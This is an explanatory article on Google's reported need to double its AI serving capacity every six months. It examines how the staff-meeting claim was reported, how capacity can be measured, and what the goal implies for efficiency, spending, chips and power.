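# Google's reported need to double its AI serving capacity every six months

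## What Google's infrastructure chief said and how it was reported

On 6 November 2025, Amin Vahdat, the executive in charge of AI infrastructure at Google, told a company-wide staff meeting that Google had to double its capacity to serve AI every six months. One of his slides referred to "the next 1000x in 4-5 years". CNBC saw the presentation and reported on it on 21 November, and other outlets soon repeated both figures. The figures are roughly consistent, since doubling every six months for five years gives a 1,024-fold increase. It is much less clear what has to double, and CNBC changed its wording on this point after publication.

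Training is the computation that produces an AI model before anyone uses it. Serving, which engineers also call inference, is the computation that runs the finished model each time a user asks a question or requests a video. When planning, a company can decide how much training to do, but its need for serving rises with the number of users and the size of their requests. Serving capacity is how much AI output the company can deliver to users in a given time. Compute is a looser term for processing power of any kind, including the power used for training and serving.

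Engineers usually count what a model reads and produces in tokens, which are short pieces of text or other data. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token for Gemini, Google's main family of models, is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. On Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), eight days before the staff meeting, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that Google was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, over twenty times as many as a year earlier. If all of that were English text, it would be roughly 100,000 words a month for every person alive.

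Google does this work partly on Nvidia chips and partly on its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Spending on chips, servers and data centres is capital expenditure (capex), the term for spending on assets that last for years. Companies deduct the cost of these assets from their profits gradually, as depreciation. On the same call, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its 2025 capex forecast from $85 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion. It had spent $24 billion in the third quarter, the vast majority of it on technical infrastructure. About 60% of that infrastructure spending went to servers and 40% to data centres and networking equipment.

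Vahdat researched computer networks and was a professor of computer science at the University of California, San Diego, before Google hired him in 2010 to work on optical circuit switching, which routes data between machines as light. At the time of the meeting he was a vice president covering machine learning, systems and cloud AI. A month later Google made him chief technologist for AI infrastructure, reporting directly to Pichai, according to an internal memo described by Albergotti (2025) in *Google names new chief of AI infrastructure buildout*. His team is responsible for custom chips, data centres, networks and the supply chain, according to his Google biography, *Amin Vahdat*. The six-month figure carries more weight than an outsider's forecast because Vahdat has to supply the capacity and was speaking to the people who would have to build it. It is still a goal that a manager presented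 to staff, and Alphabet has not included it in its guidance to investors.

### The meeting of 6 November

Vahdat's talk was titled "AI Infrastructure". The slide that made the news was headed "AI compute demand", and CNBC transcribed its text as "Now we must double every 6 months", followed by a row of dots and the line about the next 1000x. Because "double" has no object, the slide could mean that Google must double its compute, as the heading suggests, or it could describe demand that Google has to meet by whatever means it can find.

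Vahdat called competition in infrastructure the most critical and most expensive part of the AI race. Gizmodo's *Google Exec Claims Company Needs to Double Its AI Serving Capacity* gives the fullest account of what he said next. He told staff that Google's job was to build this infrastructure, but "it's not to outspend the competition, necessarily". He added that Google was still "going to spend a lot" and aimed to have systems that were more reliable, faster and easier to scale than anyone else's.

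Vahdat's remark about outspending was reported in two versions. PC Gamer's *Google needs to double its AI serving capacity 'every six months'* quotes him as saying "it's not going to outspend the competition, necessarily", which makes a comment on the purpose of the job sound more like a prediction about the budget. PC Gamer also left out his promise to spend a lot, and inferred that Google might not spend as much on its expansion as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were spending on theirs. That inference looks wrong, because Alphabet had just raised its capex forecast and told investors to expect a significant increase in 2026.

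Vahdat then told staff that Google had to multiply its capability, compute, storage and networking by a thousand at "essentially the same cost". He added that its power use, too, would "increasingly" have to stay level. Taken literally, this means that the cost of each unit of AI output must fall to roughly a thousandth of its present level. The condition on power is softer, because "increasingly" implies that Google expects its electricity use to rise for a while before levelling off. Vahdat conceded that "it won't be easy", but he expected Google to get there "through collaboration and co-design". Co-design means designing the chips, software and models together.

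Gizmodo printed this passage with its own insertion in square brackets, which made it appear that Google needed a thousand times more capability "than its competitors". PC Gamer has the same sentence without the insertion. The shorter version is much more plausible, because the slide gives a span of years for the thousandfold increase, and a lead of that size over Microsoft or Amazon would be a bizarre thing to plan for. Anyone who learned of the story from Gizmodo would have thought that Vahdat had described a contest with rivals, when the target concerns Google's growth from its own starting point.

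Vahdat listed more efficient models, new chips and closer co-design as ways to increase capacity, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. He also counted on researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, to tell the infrastructure teams what future models are likely to need, which helps because data centres take years to plan and chips take years to design. His example of progress in hardware was Ironwood, the seventh generation of the TPU, which by Google's figures is nearly 30 times as energy-efficient as the first TPU it offered to cloud customers, in 2018. That gain took seven years and is well short of a thousandfold.

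Pichai and Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, took questions from employees at the same meeting, several of them sceptical. Staff asked about the risk of an AI bubble, in which companies spend heavily on capacity that customers might never pay for. Pichai acknowledged that the worry was "definitely in the zeitgeist" but argued, as he had before, that investing too little would be the greater risk. Eberly's *Google Pushes to Double Capacity as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that he also told staff Google's finances left it better able than its competitors to absorb a downturn.

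Pichai's evidence was that Google was already turning business away. Revenue at Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and AI models to other companies, had grown 34% in a year to more than $15 billion for the quarter, and Pichai thought it would have grown faster with more compute to sell. He told staff that Google would also have won more users for Veo, its video generator, by offering it to more people in the Gemini app, "but we just couldn't because we are at a compute constraint". The week before, Ashkenazi had likewise told investors that Google had more demand than supply and expected supply to stay tight through 2026. The shortage doesn't rule out a bubble, because demand can exceed supply during a bubble too, and a free or cheap video tool will attract more users than one that charges its full cost.

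In another question, which colleagues had voted up, an employee asked how Google would keep its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capex) healthy over the next 18 to 24 months when capex was growing faster than operating income. There was good reason to ask, because in the third quarter Alphabet's operating income had risen by 9%, or by 22% without a European Commission fine, while depreciation had risen by 41%. Free cash flow was still strong, at $24.5 billion for the quarter and $73.6 billion over twelve months, but Alphabet credited part of the quarter's figure to recent changes in tax rules. Ashkenazi defended the spending by pointing to sources of new revenue, such as companies that still run their own data centres and could move to Google Cloud, but she gave staff no upper limit on it. Capex and cash flow both changed a great deal in the following year.

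### From "compute" to "serving"

CNBC's early headlines described Google as doubling its "compute capacity" every six months. CNBC later changed the headline to *Google must double AI serving capacity every 6 months to meet demand* and added a clarification that Vahdat had been talking about greater efficiency as well as greater capacity. Google declined to comment to CNBC before publication but commented to other outlets afterwards.

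Gizmodo received the longest reply. A Google spokesperson told it that the report had taken Vahdat's words out of context, and that he "was not talking about a capital buildout of anything approaching the magnitude suggested". The spokesperson said that customers were asking for much more computing capacity, and that Google was providing it through more efficient hardware, software and models "in addition to new investments". When Gizmodo asked how compute differed from serving, the spokesperson objected that the original headline made it sound as though Google were "doubling the amount of compute we have", measured in either chips or megawatts of electricity. Fortune received the part of the statement about efficiency and investment, with Ironwood as the example, and published it on 23 November in *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

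Google had good reason to care about the wording. A company that doubles its stock of chips every six months has four times as many after a year and sixteen times as many after two, and investors would want to know who was paying for them. Investors were already nervous that week, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that fears of an AI bubble had helped push all three major American stock indexes down by 1.9% or more. Their concern may have influenced the company's reply, but the reply also matches what Vahdat had told staff two weeks earlier, before the press coverage: nobody can buy a thousand times as many chips for essentially the same cost.

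CNBC had grounds for its first wording. The slide was headed "AI compute demand", and Vahdat included "compute" in his list of what Google must multiply by a thousand. Google also referred to "significantly more computing capacity" in its statement. The people involved were using one word for both the hardware and what it delivers, which will mislead people outside an engineering team, though it may be harmless within one.

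Changing the word did not clear this up for readers, because the outlets explained the terms differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted serving capacity with compute, describing compute as the physical infrastructure for training. Gizmodo took compute to mean all of a company's AI infrastructure, including training, and serving capacity to mean the ability to handle users' requests. Gizmodo's version is more accurate, because serving needs chips as much as training does, and the Veo shortage Pichai described was a shortage of compute for serving.

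Accounts further removed from the source blur the distinction, though all of them trace back to a single line on a slide. Eberly, writing for *The National CIO Review*, used the corrected phrase "serving capacity" for the six-month doubling. But in the same article, Eberly wrote that the slide said Google must grow its "AI compute infrastructure" by a factor of 1,000, which is the reading Google had rejected, and a few paragraphs later applied the thousandfold increase to compute *needs*. The Decoder wrote of a thousandfold rise in "performance".

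The wording also shaped opinions on whether the goal was realistic. PC Gamer focused on the thousandfold gain at a flat cost and said it sounded like an impossible task. Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at the research firm Futurum Equities, considered only the doubling of serving capacity and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Google could probably manage it. He named power, cooling, network bandwidth and construction time as the obstacles, but neither he nor PC Gamer gave a calculation to support their opinion.

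All of this coverage comes from CNBC, which saw the slides. The other outlets worked from CNBC's article and added at most a comment from Google or an analyst. Ten articles that repeat "the next 1000x" are therefore no better evidence for the phrase than one, and where their quotations differ, the likely cause is copying or editing rather than a second witness. Google's replies are separate but limited evidence. The spokesperson disputed what the figures implied for chips, power and spending, but referred without objection to "the capacity increases Amin described", which makes it unlikely that CNBC misreported the talk as a whole.

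Vahdat has since repeated the six-month figure in public, which gives it better support. *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that in an interview in the autumn of 2026 he expressed the target in tokens and named software and model optimisation as the main source of growth. The slide's exact wording and the condition about cost and power still depend on CNBC's account. Google has not published the presentation, so outsiders cannot check whether another slide gave the unit of measurement or the start date for the thousandfold increase.

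## What "serving capacity" and "1000x" mean

Doubling every six months produces a thousandfold increase in five years, the upper end of the slide's "4-5 years". After four years the increase is 256-fold. To reach a thousandfold in four years, Google would need to double its capacity about every 4.8 months, multiplying it by 5.6 each year instead of by four. The slide's range is probably rounded, so the four-year figure shouldn't be given much weight. Even so, small differences in pace matter over five years. If each doubling took seven months, capacity would increase 380-fold, little more than a third of the target.

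### Four ways to count capacity

All of this holds whichever measure of capacity is doubling. The simplest measure is the number of chips installed. Another is theoretical operations per second, which is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each. A third is goodput, the useful work a system delivers after accounting for failures, restarts and idle time. A fourth is the number of tokens that reach users.

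These can grow at very different rates. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips. Each generates 500 tokens a second when it is working and does useful work 60% of the time, so the company delivers 300,000 tokens a second. If it then switches to a more efficient model that generates 800 tokens a second per chip, and fixes enough faults that each chip does useful work 75% of the time, it delivers 600,000 tokens a second from the same 1,000 chips.

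| Measure (invented figures) | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Theoretical operations per second | unchanged | unchanged | none |
| Goodput, in chips' worth of useful work | 600 | 750 | 1.25-fold |
| Tokens delivered per second | 300,000 | 600,000 | 2-fold |

An executive at this company could truthfully tell staff that serving capacity had doubled, even though the company had bought no chips.

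Tokens are the closest of the four measures to what customers receive. But a token from a small, cheap model counts as much as one from the best model, so a company could hit a token target by steering users towards weaker models. Token counts also leave out work done outside the AI chips. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, rely heavily on ordinary processors to interpret each result, choose the next step and fetch stored information.

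The distinction between equipment and output is more useful than Quiroz-Gutierrez's distinction between serving capacity and training compute. It also fits Google's statement to Fortune, in which a spokesperson attributed part of the growth in "computing capacity" to more efficient software and models. Better software adds no physical infrastructure, so the spokesperson must have meant what the machines can deliver.

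### The target restated in tokens

In autumn 2026, Vahdat stated the target in tokens in an interview with Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The episode of the firm's podcast, *Training Data*, has "the Physics & Economics of Frontier AI" in its title. According to the Chinese account by 张, which was online by 7 October, Google has to double its ability to generate tokens for serving.

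This makes tokens by far the best-supported reading of the target. The evidence is still a translated paraphrase, and it came nearly a year after the staff meeting, after Google had objected to the interpretation that the target meant chips. If the translation is exact, the target covers the tokens that models generate, a narrower category than the tokens "processed" in Google's published totals.

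It is less clear how much of the growth Vahdat expects to come from software. In 张's summary, software is the main source, but Vahdat is quoted as saying only that its contribution is very likely no smaller than hardware's, which would also be true of an even split. Because the gains multiply, an even split of fourfold annual growth means that software and hardware, including purchases of more hardware, each double output every year. Over five years, each would have to contribute a 32-fold increase.

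In the transcript, Huang calls FLOPS (theoretical operations per second) a vanity metric, recalling a conversation before the recording, though 张 attributes the phrase to Vahdat. Vahdat replies that such figures are theoretical limits for a single chip and says he holds his teams to goodput instead. He explains that serving and training both depend on thousands of components working in step, so one failure can stop all of them. The system then returns to its last saved state and repeats the lost work. Vahdat compares this to solving a problem on paper and having to go back to the first line, where the effort is real but brings the answer no closer.

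With 100,000 AI chips, he added, something is always broken. Engineers would already have fixed any single common fault, so the remaining failures come from a mix of network links, chips, compilers and operating systems. One remedy is the optical switching that Google hired Vahdat to develop. When a rack of TPUs fails, the switches can redirect its connections to a spare rack within milliseconds.

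### Getting more from the same chips

Serving capacity can be written as a product:

*serving capacity = spending × hardware per dollar × output per unit of hardware × share of time in useful work*

Spending here means the total invested in serving equipment that is still running, rather than one year's budget. In the example above, spending times hardware per dollar gives 1,000 chips, output per chip is 500 tokens a second, and the useful share is 0.6. For capacity to grow fourfold in a year, the yearly growth factors of the four terms must multiply to four, so no single term has to grow fourfold.

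Better software can also raise total capacity sooner than better hardware. Better chips add capacity only as Google buys them, and Vahdat told Huang that hardware may stay in use for six years. A software improvement can speed up every compatible machine already installed, within weeks if it needs no new equipment.

The most direct way to raise output per chip is to use a smaller model, because the amount of arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the model's internal numerical settings) used. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Another approach, mixture of experts, keeps a large model but activates only part of it for each token. Shrinking a model usually reduces its quality somewhat, which may matter a lot for difficult questions but not for simple ones.

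Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data a chip has to move and, on hardware built for it, can roughly double its speed, provided the rounding errors don't make the answers too inaccurate. The gains are limited because 16 bits can be halved only four times before reaching one.

Batching, or processing many users' requests together, saves energy because chips use far more energy fetching a model's parameters from memory than calculating with them. According to 张 in *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean：AI已达初级工程师水平*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says that fetching a number takes upwards of a thousand times as much energy as one multiplication. If the ratio is exactly a thousand, a request handled alone uses 1,001 units of energy for each parameter, while one in a batch of a hundred uses 11, because all hundred share the fetch. A request in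 a batch of a thousand uses 2, and bigger batches can save little more. Batching makes users wait longer, which is why companies can charge extra for fast responses.

Speculative decoding is another approach to the same problem. A large model normally generates one token at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the model. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses together. When the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens in little more time than it would take to produce one. Google also saves intermediate results so that the model does not have to recalculate them for every new token, and it can process prompts and generate answers on separate chips, each tuned for its task.

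*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper that Vahdat co-wrote, found that the energy needed for the median text prompt in the Gemini app fell 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours. The paper attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold to better use of machines, which together account for nearly all of the fall. With the same supply of power, Google could have answered 33 times as many of these prompts. That is about five doublings in a year, compared with the target of two.

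That result makes the target look much less far-fetched, but it is a poor guide to total capacity. A median text prompt takes little computation, and the median would barely move if a small share of users began generating videos or running agents overnight, even if those users came to consume most of the power. Shorter answers would also reduce the energy used per prompt without reducing the energy used per token. The result depends heavily on what is counted, too. A kilowatt-hour was enough for 10,000 prompts under a narrower method resembling those of earlier studies, but for only 4,167 once supporting processors, idle reserve machines and cooling were included.

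Co-design may increase these gains further. In an interview reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that doubling efficiency separately in three layers of a system gives an eightfold gain, while designing the layers together can give a hundredfold one. The hundredfold figure is Patel's judgement, not a measurement. He gave a more solid example in the Chinese company DeepSeek, which designed its models around a generation of Nvidia chips. The models run well on those chips and badly on TPUs. Google designs both its models and its chips, so it can avoid that mismatch in its own products, though not always in those of its cloud customers.

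### Trading reliability for capacity

Google can also get more capacity by accepting more downtime. In April 2026, Vahdat told Latitude Media about a choice he might offer the Google teams that use his data centres. They could have machines that run 99.99% of the time ("four nines" of availability), which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, or twice the capacity at 99% ("two nines"), which allows 3.65 days. Vahdat said the teams would very often choose the extra capacity.

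Over a year, twice the capacity running 99% of the time does 1.98 times as much work as the original capacity running almost without a break. The old standard of near-constant uptime made sense when computing was a small part of the cost of a software service, because duplicate equipment and backup power added little to the total. Computing now accounts for much more of the cost, and machines held in reserve could be answering requests. An agent working overnight can wait for a repair, but someone in the middle of a conversation with a chatbot needs another site to take over.

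The doubling in this example was part of a hypothetical question, and Vahdat gave no measured figure. When the interviewer, Shayle Kann, said he didn't see such a shift taking place, Vahdat answered that "it's happening" and that working it out with internal customers had been a source of significant efficiency. Even if the gain is twofold, it would cover six months of growth at the target pace, and Google can make it only once. A further drop, from two nines to one, would mean more than five weeks of downtime a year, and there would be much less backup equipment left to remove.

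Reassigning machines has a similar limit. Vahdat told Latitude Media that teams training models want the newest equipment after a year or two, and that the sites they leave will probably switch to serving. This raises serving capacity without buying new machines. But 张 reports that Google expects serving to take half or more of its total computing demand. Once serving has half the machines, reassigning all the rest could only double its share.

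### What "the same cost" would require

Vahdat's condition that the thousandfold increase should come at "essentially the same cost" has two plausible readings. TechRadar's *Google tells employees they need to double their work every 6 months* took it to mean that total cost and power consumption stay the same. With a flat budget, output per dollar would have to quadruple every year for five years, so the cost of a token would fall by 75% a year.

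On the looser reading, Vahdat was asking for each unit of output to become much cheaper, but not promising that total spending would stay flat. The yearly improvement in cost per unit that Google needs would then depend on how fast its spending grows.

| Growth in spending per year | Output per dollar must grow each year | Cost per unit must fall each year | Spending after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
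| None | 4-fold | 75% | unchanged |
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 63% | 7.6 times as high |
| 100% | 2-fold | 50% | 32 times as high |
| 300% | none | 0% | 1,024 times as high |

The flat budget is closer to Vahdat's words, but the looser reading is closer to what Google has done, since its spending has risen steeply since the meeting. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing at Google, described progress in similar terms to Vahdat in a July 2026 interview with Shah (2026), in *Q&A*. He said that Google's latest platforms cut the cost of the same work almost by half, so that customers could serve twice as many users "at the same cost". This sales claim is plausible, but it describes only what a given sum buys, and customers remain free to spend more. If new platforms arrive every year, as Vahdat says new chips do, they supply about one of the two doublings needed each year, and software or higher spending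 must supply the other.

Choosing cheaper hardware adds less. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) compared Google's Ironwood TPU with two recent Nvidia chips, all using 8-bit arithmetic, and found that Ironwood delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar. At the full 50% advantage, moving work from Nvidia chips to TPUs would give Google about three and a half months of growth at the target pace.

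According to 龙, Patel said that SemiAnalysis' ongoing tests show the cost of serving falling about 60-fold a year and output per watt improving about 40-fold, both at equal quality. Those gains far exceed the fourfold improvement Google needs, even on a flat budget. Google has still had a shortage, in good part because customers don't stay at equal quality. Few want last year's answers at a sixtieth of the price if they can have this year's model, which may be larger or may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it replies. Patel expects computing power to stay scarce because each new model widens the range of tasks worth paying for faster than the supply of chips can grow.

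## What the target implies for spending, chips and power

Google can't reach the target by spending alone. Suppose a unit of capacity kept its 2025 price and Google bought four times as much new capacity each year as the year before. Its capital spending would rise from about $92 billion in 2025, the middle of Alphabet's forecast, to about $370 billion in 2026, $1.5 trillion in 2027 and $94 trillion in 2030. The last figure is not far short of the yearly output of the world economy. These hypothetical figures show why Vahdat attached a condition about cost to the thousandfold increase.

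### Spending since the staff meeting

Alphabet has still raised its spending quickly. In February 2026 it announced capex of $175–185 billion for the year, according to Latitude Media. S&P Global (2026) reported that the range had risen to $180–190 billion by July, and that Alphabet then raised it to $195–205 billion. The company kept that range in October.

Alphabet's quarterly capex rose 114%, from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. At that pace, spending doubles about every eleven months. Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its range for 2026.

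Alphabet expects spending to rise significantly again in 2027, but the size of the increase is less certain. Wheatley (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*, reports that Ashkenazi repeated a plan to spend more than $300 billion. The summary that introduces a machine-translated transcript of the call, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), mentions a significant increase but gives no figure. If $300 billion is right, spending would grow by about 50% in 2027, after more than doubling in 2026.

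### What is left for efficiency

At the middle of the range, capex in 2026 will be about 2.2 times what it was in 2025. If serving capacity grew by the same factor, cheaper hardware, better software and less idle time would together have to multiply it by about another 1.8 to reach the fourfold annual increase. If spending rose 50% in 2027, they would have to multiply it by 2.7 that year.

The split between hardware and software depends on how much more hardware a dollar buys each year, and Google has not published a figure for that. Vahdat used a yearly efficiency gain of 20% as an example when talking to Latitude Media, but said he was making up the number. If new platforms cut the cost of the same work almost by half, as Lohmeyer claims, the gain would be nearly 100%. The table covers that range.

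| Assumed yearly gain in hardware per dollar | Gain needed from software and uptime if spending doubles | Gain needed if spending rises 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 122% |
| 50% | 33% | 78% |
| 100% | none | 33% |

Vahdat's view that software contributes at least as much as hardware fits these figures fairly well. If the two contribute equally, the growth in capex alone covers hardware's share in 2026. In 2027, if spending rises by 50%, each dollar would also have to buy a third more hardware, a much smaller gain than Lohmeyer claims for the newest platforms.

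These sums are rough, because capex is a poor measure of serving capacity. About 40% of it goes to data centres and networking equipment. Vahdat told Huang that Google plans buildings to last 25 to 30 years, so part of the 2026 spending pays for space that later chips will fill. Higher prices for memory or other components would raise capex without adding capacity. Google also uses some of its machines for training and rents others to cloud customers. But it rents capacity from other cloud companies too, which lets it serve more users without adding to capex.

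The target covers all the capacity in operation, while capex pays only for what Google adds. Suppose the buildings and equipment in use at the end of 2025 had cost $250 billion, an invented figure. Adding $200 billion in 2026 would multiply the total by 1.8, even though yearly spending had grown 2.2-fold. If each new dollar bought 50% more hardware than the old ones had, the additions would be worth $300 billion at the old prices, and the total would grow 2.2-fold. Software and uptime would then have to add about 80%, rather than the 33% in the table. The gap narrows if spending keeps growing at the same rate for several years, because recent purchases come to make up most of the total.

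### How Alphabet is paying

In November 2025, an employee asked about free cash flow over the next 18 to 24 months. It turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at minus $5.9 billion, and fell to minus $9.1 billion in the third, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Over twelve months it was still positive, at $19.7 billion, but 73% lower than a year earlier.

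Besides capex, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Commission fine in the third quarter, and Rijo found that building up inventory took another $3.2 billion. Much of the year's inventory build-up appears to be TPU systems that Google is preparing to sell to other companies. Without the fine and the inventory build-up, free cash flow would have been only slightly negative. The fourth quarter looks harder. Alphabet's operations brought in an average of about $42 billion a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, so capex of $63 billion or more would leave a gap of over $20 billion unless operating cash flow rises sharply.

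Alphabet has more than covered the shortfall by borrowing and selling shares. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no stock. Its long-term debt reached $125.1 billion, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier. In June it announced that it was raising $84.8 billion in equity, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, to fund AI infrastructure.

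It has also promised to spend much more. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, puts the commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing at $1.08 trillion, some running past 2031. The largest item is $924.4 billion in purchase commitments. Data centre and energy supply leases that have not yet begun total $130.5 billion, and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment total $98.5 billion. These three items add up to $1.15 trillion, so the $1.08 trillion figure must exclude some of them. The purchase commitments also include video rights, so not all of the spending is for AI capacity.

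The guarantees cost Google nothing unless the other companies fail to pay. That is most likely to happen if demand for AI falls, which is also when Google would have spare capacity of its own.

### Whether Google is building too much

Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 13% the day after its third-quarter results, wiping out more than $500 billion of market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Some of the fall had little to do with data centres. Growth in search revenue had slowed to 12%, and an $8.7 billion paper loss on investments had reduced earnings.

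Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told Wheatley that AI spending had previously hurt only Alphabet's cash flow but was now reducing profits too, and that the pressure would grow as depreciation rose. Alphabet's operating income was 30% higher than a year earlier, but slightly lower than in the previous quarter and below analysts' forecasts.

Monteiro is right that depreciation is rising. It was $8.4 billion in the quarter, up 49%, while capex was six times as large. If Alphabet spends $120 billion on servers in 2026, or 60% of its capex, and writes them off evenly over six years, those servers will add $20 billion a year to its costs, or $5 billion a quarter, excluding buildings.

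Google replies that it has more customers than it can serve. Cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, and the division's operating margin widened from 23.7% to 36.2%. Customers had signed contracts for a further $561 billion of cloud business, and Google expects to record just over 55% of that as revenue within 24 months. Pichai told investors about early demand for Argon, a Gemini 4 model released two weeks earlier. He said its use on the developer platform grew 3.5 times as fast in its first week as Gemini 3's had, despite limits on computing power. Management expects returns on the investment to be well above the cost of capital.

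Google's use of rented capacity is better evidence of a shortage than any of its forecasts. According to S&P Global, Alphabet warned in July that its margins would suffer because it was using other companies' more expensive cloud capacity to ease the shortage, and 网易 reports that it planned to use more in the fourth quarter. A company with idle machines would have no reason to rent more. Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, called Alphabet's difficulty "a 'how do we pay for it' problem not a 'nobody wants it' problem".

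Lango's description fits 2026, but we can't infer much from it about the end of the decade. The cloud contracts are worth less than Alphabet's purchase commitments, although Google will also use the equipment for search, advertising and its own apps. One $16.8 billion contract is with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake, but it makes up only about 3% of Alphabet's total backlog. Faster progress in software could also leave Google owning or owing money on hardware it no longer needs, if it gets far more tokens out of each machine and demand doesn't keep up.

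### Chips

Google says Ironwood is nearly 30 times as energy-efficient as its first cloud TPU, released in 2018, which is a gain of about 63% a year over seven years. The 2018 chip was second-generation and Ironwood is seventh-generation, so efficiency roughly doubled with each generation, and a new one arrived about every 17 months. If Google released a generation every year, the pace Vahdat described to Latitude Media, and each still doubled efficiency, the annual gain would rise to 100%. But engineers may not manage as large a step in 12 months as they did in 17.

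To keep to a yearly schedule, Google works on five or six chip generations at once. According to 张, one is in mass production, while others are in testing, nearly ready for manufacture, in design, or still a concept. For chips in design, the infrastructure teams and Google DeepMind try to predict how models will change over three to four years. Late design changes are expensive, but Vahdat said Google would consider delaying the handover of a chip's final design to the manufacturer if DeepMind found a large enough improvement. Google also uses Gemini to help design the chips that future versions of Gemini will run on.

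Google's eighth generation of AI chips, released in 2026, is the first it has split into two designs, the 8t for training and the 8i for serving. A single chip for both jobs had to compromise on each. Vahdat said that as serving takes up more of Google's computing, the gains from specialising have begun to outweigh the loss of flexibility.

Google limited that loss by making each chip able to do the other's work, at lower performance. If the 8i could not train models, Google would have to predict how much training and serving it would need over the six years the hardware might last, and an error would leave it with the wrong mix of chips. The split should raise serving output per dollar, but Vahdat gave no figure for the gain.

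The shortage extends beyond AI chips. Agents have increased demand for ordinary processors, storage and networks as well as for TPUs, because an agent can send its next request within milliseconds, while a person using a chatbot reads each answer before typing again. Vahdat said that placing the ordinary processors beside the TPUs gives up some of the benefit of a building designed for AI racks, but placing them in another building adds delay, cost and more points of failure.

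Google also sells complete TPU systems for use in customers' own data centres, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Google expects these sales to grow markedly in 2027. They bring in revenue, but TPUs in customers' data centres don't add to Google's own serving capacity.

### Power

张 reports that Vahdat regards electricity as the most fundamental constraint on Google's expansion. Vahdat thinks Google can solve its other problems given time, but expects power to remain a limit for the long term. In April 2026 he had been less willing to single out power. He told Latitude Media that the bottleneck was labour at ten in the morning, power at noon and chips at two in the afternoon, "every single day". When Kann asked what he would fix if Pichai told him to spend $300 billion, Vahdat couldn't choose, because everything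 was already at its limit. By October, Alphabet was reportedly planning to spend more than $300 billion in 2027.

Google's power needs depend on how quickly output per watt improves. If chips' energy efficiency kept improving by 63% a year, they would do about 11 times as much work with the same energy after five years. To reach a thousandfold increase without using more power, Google would also need software to increase output 90-fold, or about 2.5-fold every year. If software only doubled output each year, Google would need 2.8 times as much power for serving after five years. If software improved output by 50% a year, Google would need about 12 times as much.

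Google has to forecast demand well before it needs the electricity. If a new site and its grid connection take two to three years to plan and build, the target requires capacity to grow between 16-fold and 64-fold in that time. Small forecasting errors become large over such a period. If demand doubled every seven months instead of every six, it would grow 35-fold in three years, and Google would have planned for about 80% more capacity than it needed.

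Google prefers to draw this power from the grid. Vahdat said in the interview with Huang that a data centre that supplied all its own electricity and aimed for 99.99% availability would need about twice the generating capacity it used. A utility can share its reserves among many customers whose demand peaks at different times. Google says it pays for the new transmission lines and substations its sites require, so that other customers don't have to.

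When the grid can't deliver in time, Google can generate power on site. Vahdat gave the example of needing one gigawatt in a year when the utility could supply only 700 megawatts. Google might build solar panels and batteries to fill the gap, then send power back to the grid during the hottest months. He also told Latitude Media that this "bridge power" could come from gas turbines, possibly mobile ones that Google could move once the grid connection was ready. Kann asked whether this would leave the industry with generators it no longer needed. Vahdat said he would "love to have that problem" but did not expect a surplus in the next few years.

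Google can also reduce its power consumption when the grid is under strain, which is called demand response. By March 2026 it had agreed with utilities to provide a gigawatt of it. A utility normally has to build enough capacity for the worst week of the year. If Google cuts back during that week, the utility can connect its data centres without building as much.

Demand response might require a site to give up 20% to 40% of its capacity for a week, with software deciding which work to delay and which to move elsewhere. Vahdat thinks the industry has invested too little in this software. Demand response also depends on customers accepting lower availability, which he says many Google teams are willing to do in exchange for more capacity.

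Serving is easier to fit around the available power than training is. Google wants to put a gigawatt of the newest chips in one place for a large training run, but it can serve models from much smaller sites, some of only 10 megawatts. Models still take long enough to produce each token that a user in San Francisco might not notice if the answer came from the East Coast. Google can therefore use spare power in places unsuitable for training, although Vahdat said a few large sites are generally easier to build than many small ones. As models become faster, distance will matter more, and Google will have to put more serving capacity close to users.

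## How the target compares with measured growth

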